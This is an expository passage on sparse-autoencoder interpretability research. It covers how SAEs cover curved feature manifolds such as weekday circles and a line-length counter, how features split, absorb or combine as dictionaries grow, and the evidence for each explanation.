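*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to how often the months occur together in text. That frequency depends only on the interval between two months, so March and May occur together as often as June and August. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. If the slowest waves dominate, the best two-dimensional summary of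 the table puts month a at (cos 2πa/12, sin 2πa/12), so the months form a circle.

The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that names two months. They prove that this is expected if a hidden variable, here the time of year, controls which words occur together. For example, "snow" would still occur more often with January and February than with July. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a sphere for objects in the night sky. These results support Prieto and colleagues' explanation that their own circle of months comes from joint activity.

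### How an SAE covers a curve

A feature manifold is a concept that the model represents as a curve or surface rather than as a single direction. Each SAE feature has only one direction, so an SAE needs several features to cover different parts of a curve.

An SAE can reconstruct a circle of radius 1 in a plane with four features, one pointing each way along each of two axes. It needs both directions on each axis because activations can't be negative, and most points need two active features. With more features, the SAE can give each one its own arc and use a single active feature per point, which leaves a small error at the edges of the arc. For n evenly spaced directions, neighbors are 360/n degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n). The error is largest halfway between two neighbors, where its square is sin²(180°/n).

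| Evenly spaced directions | Angle between neighbors | Cosine between neighbors | Largest squared error with one active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 7.2° | 0.99 | 0.004 |

Seven features, one per weekday, are therefore not especially close to their neighbors, but if there were fifty, neighboring features would be nearly identical. Most of the reduction in error also comes from the first 12 directions. Going from 12 to 50 lowers the largest error by only about 0.06, so an SAE may do better to use those 38 features for something else.

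Features on the same circle can also be far apart. With seven evenly spaced directions, days two steps apart have a cosine of −0.22, and days three steps apart −0.90. Real weekday features probably also share a component that means "weekday", which would raise these cosines. If that component made up half of each direction's squared length, the cosines for days one, two and three steps apart would be 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. Someone browsing near a Monday feature could then find Tuesday and Sunday but miss Thursday.

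Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each feature covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. Covering a circle this way could be one cause of feature splitting. But the loss kept falling only when every point was the same distance from the center. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Varying distances are more realistic, since points on the weekday circle in GPT-2 also vary in their distance from the center.

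If SAEs often cut curves into very fine pieces, many features should have a neighbor with a cosine close to 1. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbors at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest-neighbor cosines were well above those of random directions, but in some dictionaries only 10 to 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined more closely, which had about 262,000 features, these near-identical neighbors were all dead. The results are evidence against SAEs often cutting curves into as many as fifty pieces, but not against their cutting them into seven or twelve.

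### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed example of a curve covered by features comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten features for this count in a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises.

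They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. The ten features, two or three of which are active at a time, reconstruct the curve closely, though the reconstruction has slight kinks near each feature's direction. Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than otherwise, and replacing the count within the subspace changed where the model broke the line.

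Neighboring features on the curve have positive cosines with each other, features further apart have negative ones, and features even further apart have positive ones again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this rippling results from packing many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. A map of decoder directions could therefore place two features close together even though their counts are far apart.

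They also fitted a straight line to the count, and it accounted for 98.5% of the variance. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a quantity along one direction.

### Fragments across redundant features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how SAEs handle curves and surfaces in general. They distinguish three outcomes:

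- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the curve, and their activations serve as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own region, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They prove that capture follows for a curve lying in k dimensions if the dictionary contains k features that span those dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of features in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Real dictionaries contain many closer pairs, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a slower, idealized method for choosing the active features.

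In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and values of K from 3 to 25. Low values of K led to shattering, intermediate values to capture, and high values to dilution.

The capture score was highest when K was near 4, which is surprisingly low. The shapes need between two and three dimensions each on average, so capturing four at once should take about ten active features. The features formed their clearest groups when K was about 8 to 16, which fits this count better.

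They trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used sets of texts that varied in one respect, such as temperature, age, color, year or day of the week. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions the concept needed, so they concluded that dilution is the normal outcome.

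The individual features fit this account. Some of the features for calendar years are active on every year with the same last digit, and others carry information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, shows a feature labeled as cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and one labeled as extreme heat at the other.

The conclusion that SAEs fragment curves is convincing, but the fragmentation may be less severe than the number of extra features suggests. For example, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day, so some of the features may represent the time instead of the day.

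Bhalla and colleagues then looked for a way to find such groups without knowing the concept beforehand. They took the top three features for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Decoder cosine failed to sort the nine features by concept. One of the two measures that worked best was the coupling in an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each feature i has a state sᵢ of 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the model gives a pattern of states the probability

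p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. Here hᵢ reflects how common feature i is, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j affect each other's odds of being active when all the other features stay the same. If J is 0.5, activating one feature multiplies the odds of the other by e², or about 7. Features that take turns along a curve have negative couplings, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by the size of the coupling and ignored its sign. This recovered the groups for temperature, color and political bias, and turned up a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

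Decoder cosine failed in the nine-feature test, even though Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering decoder directions. They used whole dictionaries, in which a chain of neighbors can connect distant parts of a circle. Three features spread evenly around a circle have cosines of −0.5 with one another, apart from any shared component, and no features in between to connect them. Nine features are also too few to show which measure works better in general.

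Bhalla and colleagues also compared their SAEs with one another and found that the shape of a given concept matched well, even though the decoder directions matched poorly. Some of the match in shape is expected, because every SAE was reconstructing the same activations. The directions can still differ because a circle has no natural starting point, so two SAEs can divide it at different angles and both reconstruct it well. The circle may therefore be a more stable object to map than any of the features that cover it.

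### Parallelograms

If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", the four words form a parallelogram. With a, b, c and d for their vectors in that order, this means

b − a ≈ d − c

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms among the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. They also included trapezoids, in which the two steps are parallel but differ in length, and called both parallelograms and trapezoids "crystals". One of their examples is Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. The paper also makes claims about larger regions and the overall shape of the dictionary.

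It makes sense to look for trapezoids among decoder directions of length one, because rescaling vectors to that length can turn a parallelogram into a trapezoid. Suppose the vectors for "man" and "woman" are perpendicular and of length one, and adding a third perpendicular vector of length one, for royalty, gives "king" and "queen". The four words then form a parallelogram. After "king" and "queen" are rescaled to length one, the step between them is still parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", but only 0.71 times as long. The other two sides are no longer parallel, and the cosine between them is 0.85.

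Li and colleagues computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped these differences with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. A cluster of similar differences would represent one relation, such as country to capital. They reported that their first search among SAE features found mostly noise.

The method may have contributed to this. Any two differences that start from the same feature have a cosine of about 0.5, even if all the features involved are unrelated and perpendicular. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 16,383 differences start from each feature. K-means could easily group those differences together, and the group would represent a shared feature rather than a shared relation.

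Li and colleagues instead suspected that properties unrelated to meaning were hiding the parallelograms, and they switched from SAE features to the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations. In the earliest layer, the direction in which the differences between the words in each pair varied most reflected word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are about the same length, so the two country-to-capital differences don't match.

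To remove such distractors, they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It looks for directions w that make the ratio

wᵀBw / wᵀWw

as large as possible, where B measures how much the average difference varies from one relation to another, and W how much the differences vary within a relation. Word length varies a lot among pairs of countries and capitals, so it adds to W and LDA discards it. After this step, the differences for each relation formed much tighter groups, and the parallelograms and trapezoids looked far better.

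This improvement is hard to interpret, because LDA is given the relation labels and is designed to tighten the labeled groups. When there are fewer word pairs than the activations' 2,304 dimensions, some projection will generally collapse each group to a single point, even if the labels are random. Li and colleagues don't report testing the projection on held-out word pairs or comparing it with one fitted to shuffled labels. Word length is a plausible distractor, but the neat shapes after LDA are not strong evidence of parallelograms, even in the activations.

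The evidence is weaker still for SAE features. Li and colleagues argue that features in early layers often correspond to single tokens and resemble those tokens' activations, so the result might carry over to them. But they don't report repeating the search on decoder directions after removing the distractors, so the only search among SAE features is still the one that found mostly noise. A fair test would be to find a feature dedicated to each word in a set of known country-capital pairs, remove distractor directions learned from other words, and check whether the steps from country to capital are more parallel than when countries and capitals are matched at random.

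## How features split as dictionaries grow

The number of features that cover the weekday circle depends on dictionary size. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) compared SAEs of different widths for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest, with 768 features, has a single feature for weekdays. The one with 49,152 features has a separate feature for each day, plus a few that are active on several days. The single feature's direction is close to the average of the day features' directions.

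Feature splitting is the replacement of one broad feature by several narrower ones. The split may follow distinctions that the model makes, or, as Shi and colleagues point out, it may only help the SAE reach a lower loss. Larger dictionaries also have features for concepts that smaller ones lack, and these features change a map differently than splitting does.

### The three base64 features

The best-studied split is the base64 feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096, the main base64 feature skips some strings, and two other features are active on those. Together, the three are active on about the same tokens as the single feature in the smaller dictionary.

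Two of the three features are easy to tell apart, because one is active mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The main difference in their predictions is that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this comes from the tokenizer, which merges neighboring digits. It turns "89" into one token rather than two, so the token after a digit is almost certain not to be another digit.

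The third feature had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. (Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, and three spaces become "ICAg".) This clue led Bricken and colleagues to decode the strings on which each feature was most active. Only the third feature's top examples contained stretches that decoded to ordinary ASCII text.

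This is good evidence that the split follows a real difference between strings, because the decoding test doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a label. But the test covers only the strongest activations, and features tend to be less specific when they are weakly active.

Some features split by context rather than by kind of text. Small dictionaries have features active on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many features for "P", each of which is active in a different context and affects the model's prediction of the next token differently.

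### Tracing a split between dictionaries

To trace splits, Bricken and colleagues compared the activations of features in different dictionaries. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity between activations twice, once on only the tokens where the first feature is active and once on only those where the second is active, and kept the higher value. They linked the two features if this value exceeded about 0.4.

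Restricting the comparison to tokens where the narrow feature is active keeps that feature from looking unrelated to a broad one just because it is rarer. Suppose a broad feature is active on 100 tokens and a narrow one on 4 of those, all at the same strength. Their ordinary activation similarity is 4/√(100 × 4) = 0.2. On the narrow feature's 4 tokens, both are equally active, so the restricted similarity is 1.

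The threshold is lenient. If each feature activates at constant strength, the restricted similarity is the square root of the share of the rarer feature's tokens on which the other feature is also active. A similarity of 0.4 then requires only 16% overlap, so one narrow feature could be linked to several broad features that have little in common. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing much of the splitting.

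In the main example in "Towards Monosemanticity", the 512-feature dictionary has three features for technical writing. The larger dictionaries have separate features for "the" and "a", and for different subjects. One feature, for abstract algebra and topology, raises the logits of words like "quotient" and "subgroup", while another, for gravitation and field theory, raises those of "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

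A feature in a larger dictionary can link to more than one feature in a smaller one, so the links form a graph with merges rather than a tree. For example, if a small dictionary had one feature for "the" and another for physics, a feature for "the" in physics papers would link to both.

The lenient threshold probably accounts for some of these merges, but merges also occur under a stricter rule. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) linked GPT-2 features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and some features in the larger dictionary had several parents. They illustrate this with a feature for blue squares that combines a feature for blue with a feature for squares. If the two parent directions are perpendicular and contribute equally, the combination has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, just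 above the threshold. A feature cannot reach the threshold with three mutually perpendicular parents.

The tracing method can also rule out merges from the start. O'Neill and colleagues matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the feature in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. Every feature then has exactly one parent, so the links form a set of trees whatever the data. Even features with no real counterpart in the smaller dictionary are given a parent. O'Neill and colleagues found some that shared little meaning or activity with their nearest match, which suggests that the smaller dictionary had missed those concepts.

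### Refinement and new coverage

Both kinds of growth appear around San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the dictionary of about 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The eleven features refine a concept that the smallest dictionary already had. The two larger dictionaries also add new coverage, a group of earthquake features in the same neighborhood. The nearest features in the smallest dictionary are unrelated to earthquakes.

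Templeton and colleagues told these cases apart by reading the features. Leask and colleagues developed a numerical test called stitching, which adds one feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction improves:

x̂* = x̂ + f d

Here x̂ is the small dictionary's reconstruction, and f and d are the activation and decoder direction of the added feature. Suppose the activation vector has a component of length 2 along d. If the small dictionary misses this component, the component contributes 4 to the squared error, which adding the feature removes. If the small dictionary already reconstructs the component, adding the feature counts it twice and raises the squared error from 0 to 4.

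In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary mostly reduced the error, while those above 0.7 for at least one feature mostly increased it. Leask and colleagues therefore used this threshold as a shortcut for separating new features from refinements. They lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the same similarity can indicate a refinement in one model and a new feature in another.

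One new feature in the GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 is active on "make sure". The closest features in the dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this feature is active, the small dictionary's error exceeds the large one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 elsewhere. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were new by the 0.7 threshold. Bussmann and Leask found that adding all of them to the small dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full larger dictionary has an error 18% lower.

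Bussmann and Leask put the general share of new features at about 35%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a similar figure, that only a third of the features are new when a dictionary doubles in size, as a sign of how hard SAEs are to scale. These shares make refinement look more dominant than it is, because half of a doubled dictionary would match the old one even if no features had split. In the step from 768 to 1,536 features, 879 features cover what the original 768 did, an increase of only 111. If every old feature kept a counterpart, about 86% of the 768 added features cover something new. Even if only a third of the doubled dictionary were new, that would still be two thirds of the added features.

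Many broad features also persist while narrower ones appear beside them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match (a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones.

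Matching features by direction could mistake a broad feature's narrow child for the broad feature itself. But Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation between their activations, and 60% to 66% still persisted. If activation strength is constant, a rare feature that is active only where its parent is would have to cover about half of the parent's texts to reach a correlation of 0.7. One of eleven children that split those texts equally would reach only about 0.3. This is strong evidence that features don't simply become narrower as a dictionary grows, at least in these two models. Features for single tokens in context may behave differently.

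A broad feature can also narrow in a larger dictionary and become broad again in a still larger one. In the dictionary of 512, one feature detected between 88% and 100% of the tested inputs for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the matching feature still detected every "ah" input but only 24% to 39% of the others, which had their own features. A general feature for the letter "a" returned in much larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues had allowed more active features per text in the larger dictionaries. When they allowed the same number in the smaller ones, the dip in coverage disappeared. Anyone comparing maps of two dictionary sizes should therefore check that the SAEs are about equally sparse.

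### Which concepts get their own feature

As dictionaries grow, they tend to gain features for common concepts before rare ones. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a phrase naming the concept and took the five most active features on the phrase's last token. Claude described each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For example, a feature described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman feature, but it would just pass if the description said "especially" instead of "such as".

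The figure of about 60% for London's boroughs in the largest dictionary comes from this test, which can miss a dedicated feature that isn't among the five most active. A combination of features can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

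The table applies the rule that a concept has a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency is about one divided by the number of live features.

| Features | Share live | Live features | Frequency for an even chance, roughly | San Francisco features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 98% | 1.0 million | Once per 1.0 million tokens | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 65% | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
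| 33,554,432 | 35% | 11.7 million | Once per 11.7 million tokens | 11 |

A fruit whose name occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably first get its own feature in the largest dictionary. It is about five times too rare for the smallest dictionary and about half as common as the middle one requires, but more than twice as common as the largest requires. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live features. The rule gives only the odds that a concept has its own feature, and the frequencies are approximate because, for example, a search for the metal "lead" also counts the verb.

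Michaud and colleagues show why frequency should matter so much. They assume that each concept is either present or absent, that one feature reconstructs it perfectly, and that missing any concept when it is present adds the same amount to the loss. A feature then reduces the average loss in proportion to how often its concept occurs, so the best dictionary of N features covers the N most common concepts.

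Curves could break this pattern if each extra feature on a very common curve keeps reducing the loss a little, because that feature may reduce the total loss more than the first feature for a rare concept. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts because nearly all the other features went to a single curve. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. The Claude dictionaries don't seem to have reached this extreme, since their coverage of rare words kept pace with the number of live features.

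Rare concepts also require more training data. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the data needed should grow in proportion to the number of features. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs repeatedly on stored activations and checked when adding more distinct activations stopped helping. In their longest runs, a dictionary of about 16,000 features needed 20 to 40 million distinct activations. The requirement doubled each time the dictionary doubled, reaching 160 to 320 million for about 128,000 features, so every dictionary size needed about 1,200 to 2,400 activations per feature. The experiment measured reconstruction, so it supports the reasoning only indirectly.

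### Whether feature counts level off

If a model has a limited stock of features, a large enough dictionary should eventually stop finding more. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure they call the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the dictionary's total activation. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Splitting increases F. When one of four equally active features divides evenly into three, F rises from 4 to about 5.3.

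Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks, each requiring the network to decide whether a set of four bits contains an odd number of ones, and then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 features on those neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising across all the sizes tested, which they attribute to features splitting without any real distinction between them. The strongest penalty, 10, suppressed the features altogether.

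The plateau shows that the number of effective features doesn't have to keep rising as a dictionary grows, but it is weak evidence about language models. The tasks involve only twelve bits, so there is little for the network to represent. F also gives very little weight to rare features. If a dictionary has 1,000 equally active features and gains another 1,000 that together account for 1% of the total activation, F rises only from 1,000 to about 1,058. A language model's dictionary could keep adding features for rare concepts while F barely rose. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks, not as a literal count.

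The GPT-2 dictionaries show diminishing returns but no plateau. In Leask and colleagues' figures, doubling the dictionary from 768 features cuts reconstruction error by 18%, and the last doubling, to 98,304, still cuts it by 6%. All of these SAEs trained on 300 million tokens, so the largest may have needed more data. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the missing boroughs suggest that even 12 million live features leave out much of what the model represents.

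### What growth does to a map

When features split, the new features fill in regions that a smaller dictionary already had. Suppose UMAP links each feature to its 15 nearest neighbors. In the smallest Claude dictionary, all 15 links from the one San Francisco feature go to features for other things, which pull it into a wider region, perhaps one for places. In the largest dictionary, each of the eleven San Francisco features can link to the ten others, leaving only five links to features outside the group. San Francisco may then appear as a distinct region on the map, even though the language model hasn't changed.

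A region can gain features and still shrink relative to the rest of the map. Base64 went from 1 feature in 512 to 3 in 4,096, which reduced its share by more than half. The San Francisco group grew elevenfold, but its share stayed about the same because the total number of live features grew by about as much.

Features for newly covered concepts can appear in parts of the map that are already occupied. The earthquake features, for example, are new but lie in the San Francisco neighborhood of the map. UMAP would also pull a single new feature, like the one for "make sure", toward its nearest neighbors, however distant. A new island is more likely when a dictionary gains a group of closely related features.

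A map of the larger dictionary alone can't show which features refine those in a smaller dictionary and which cover something new. A researcher with both dictionaries for the same layer could color each dot on the larger one's map by its feature's highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller one. Regions with high values would contain mostly refinements, and regions with low values mostly new coverage. The threshold between them was 0.7 in GPT-2 and 0.4 in Gemma, so the researcher would need to find it for each model with a stitching test.

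## Competing explanations of feature splitting

The eleven San Francisco features in the largest Claude dictionary lie close together. Claude itself may have eleven similar directions, which the smaller dictionaries merged into one or two features. But SAE training can also produce such a cluster from nearly perpendicular directions in the model. The four main explanations proposed for splitting differ in how much of the closeness they attribute to the language model.

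Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has a very large number of true features in tight groups, and that a wider dictionary summarizes them in more detail. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that the sparsity penalty instead leads SAEs to learn common combinations of features, such as the word "the" together with mathematical prose. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate wherever a more specific one takes over its role. Michaud and colleagues consider a fourth possibility, that the SAE divides a curve or surface into ever smaller pieces.

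| Explanation | What the language model contains | Why the narrow features are close | What a wider dictionary should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer true features | Many similar directions | The model's own directions are close | Splitting stops once every direction has a feature |
| Combined features | Fewer directions, roughly perpendicular | They share a part | Combinations of more and more parts |
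| Absorption | A general direction and specific ones that occur with it | Each specific feature contains some of the general direction | More gaps in the general feature |
| Pieces of a curve | A curve or surface | They cover adjacent pieces | Neighbors with cosines approaching 1 |

All four predict that features from the same split will be close, so a cluster on a map can't decide between them.

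### Six parts or nine combinations

Leask and colleagues illustrate combined features with three colors and three shapes. Suppose the model has six perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each color and shape, and every input has one color and one shape. A dictionary of six features can represent any input with two active features. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", and represent any input with only one active feature.

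Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the larger one has a lower penalty. With decoder directions of length one, the activations add up to 2 in the small dictionary and to √2 (about 1.41) in the large one. Training therefore favors the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though they contain no new information.

The decoder direction for "blue square" is (blue + square)/√2, and its cosine similarity with "blue circle" is

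½ (blue + square) · (blue + circle) = ½

Each combination has a cosine of 0.5 with the four others that share its color or its shape, and 0 with the remaining four. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, a cosine of 0.5 is almost 14 standard deviations above the average for random directions. A map would show the nine combinations as a connected group but the six parts as unrelated points.

Till applies the same reasoning to Bricken and colleagues' many features for "the". The model may have one direction for the word, one for mathematical writing and one for physics writing. Features for "the" in mathematics and in physics would then be close because both contain the word's direction. A wider dictionary could add a third part, such as a direction for topology, which would explain why features become more specific. Two combinations that share two of their three equal parts have a cosine of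 0.67.

Combinations can also crowd out rare concepts. Suppose a missing concept adds 1 to the loss and each active feature adds 0.1. A feature that combines two concepts lowers the loss by 0.1 whenever both are present. Using that feature for a rarer concept instead would lower the loss by 0.9 whenever that concept was present. The combination is better if the pair is more than nine times as common as the rare concept.

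Till proposed testing this by penalizing decoder directions that are not perpendicular. If the model's own directions are close together, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. One reader of the post tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active features. This was a quick experiment, but it suggests that much of the closeness between an SAE's decoder directions is unnecessary for good reconstruction.

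### How a general feature gets gaps

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both the word and its first letter will have a direction for each present on that word. Call the general direction, "starts with S", p (the parent) and the specific one, "short", c (the child), and suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors.

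An SAE could learn a feature for each and activate both on "short". Chanin and colleagues show that it can lower its penalty by moving a share δ of the parent direction into the child's feature. The child's decoder direction becomes c + δp, and the encoder lowers the parent feature's activation on "short" to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still perfect:

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The two activations now add up to 2 − δ instead of 2. In this proof, the child's decoder direction can be longer than one, but the result also holds if every direction has length one, because the sum is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

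At δ = 1, the parent feature is inactive on "short", and the cosine between the two features is

p · (c + p) / ‖c + p‖ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Two children that have both absorbed the same parent have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, as do two color combinations that share a part. A child that has absorbed its parent also has the same cosine with that parent as a color combination has with one of its parts. Cosines alone therefore can't distinguish absorption from combination.

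Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an experiment with four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One direction occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare directions occurred only together with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair and still recovered the other two. The directions were identical in both runs, so the closeness came entirely from the training objective and from which directions occurred together. A cluster on a feature map is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the language model has similar directions.

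In a real model, absorption may barely change a feature's position. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own feature. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction for an initial S. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with this direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as active on that word, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

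Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers took the S direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the feature had absorbed the spelling information. However, if a child feature is five times as strong as the parent it absorbs, their cosine is only 1/√26, or about 0.20. Absorbing a minor property like spelling can therefore leave a gap in the general feature without making the two features neighbors on a map.

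Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They counted only cases where the main features were inactive and a single other feature clearly took over, so they probably missed some, such as those where the general feature weakens but stays active. In a version of the small experiment where the child occurred with its parent only 95% of the time, the parent feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present. All the tests on real models concern first letters, where the right answer is known, so it is less clear how common absorption is among topic features.

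### Taking features apart with a second SAE

To look for combined features in GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues extended stitching so that it could replace features as well as add them. Using the 0.7 threshold, they linked refinements in the larger dictionary to their matches in the smaller one, then swapped each connected group as a unit. By adding new features and swapping groups, they moved in four steps from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288.

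Adding new features raised the average number of active features per token. Swapping groups of features almost always lowered this number, with mixed effects on reconstruction. Combined features would produce this drop because they represent the same information with fewer active features.

Retraining the SAE does not fully explain the new features. Two dictionaries of the same width matched on 94% of their features by the 0.7 rule, but 43% of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no match in the 768-feature dictionary.

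They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on decoder directions instead of the language model's activations. In the color example, a meta-SAE trained on the nine combinations could recover the six parts, with two active for each combination. The meta-SAE they trained had 2,304 meta-features and reconstructed the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-features per direction and explained 55.47% of the variance.

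The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Absorption predicts the last part, because the Einstein feature would take over the spelling information from a general feature. The feature for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R.

To test whether the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, while random guessing would get 20%. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

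The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size, then retrained the encoder. This made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. They conclude that features in large dictionaries are often combinations of features in small ones.

The resemblance between the features of the meta-SAE and those of a small ordinary SAE is limited evidence that features are combinations of simpler parts. If the model instead had tight groups of finer true features, both SAEs would probably learn the center of each group, so their features would still match. The better evidence is that one feature, such as the Einstein feature, can have several parts from unrelated groups. But this evidence also depends on the meta-SAE, which has its own sparsity constraint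 and could learn combined or absorbed parts. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance may be specific to individual features.

Leask and colleagues make a good case that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They suggest choosing the width that works best for a given task. When they used single features to classify text on eight datasets, the effect of width varied by dataset. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Claude's.

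### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell asks which features can exist at all in a dictionary that minimizes reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The theory replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal one that always finds the best activations. If no small change to the activations can lower the loss, every pair of features has to satisfy a condition. For features 1 and 2, where feature 2 has activation z₂ with average m₂ and is sometimes inactive, −cos θ₁₂ must lie within the range of

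(z₂ − m₂) / m₂

on inputs where feature 1 is inactive.

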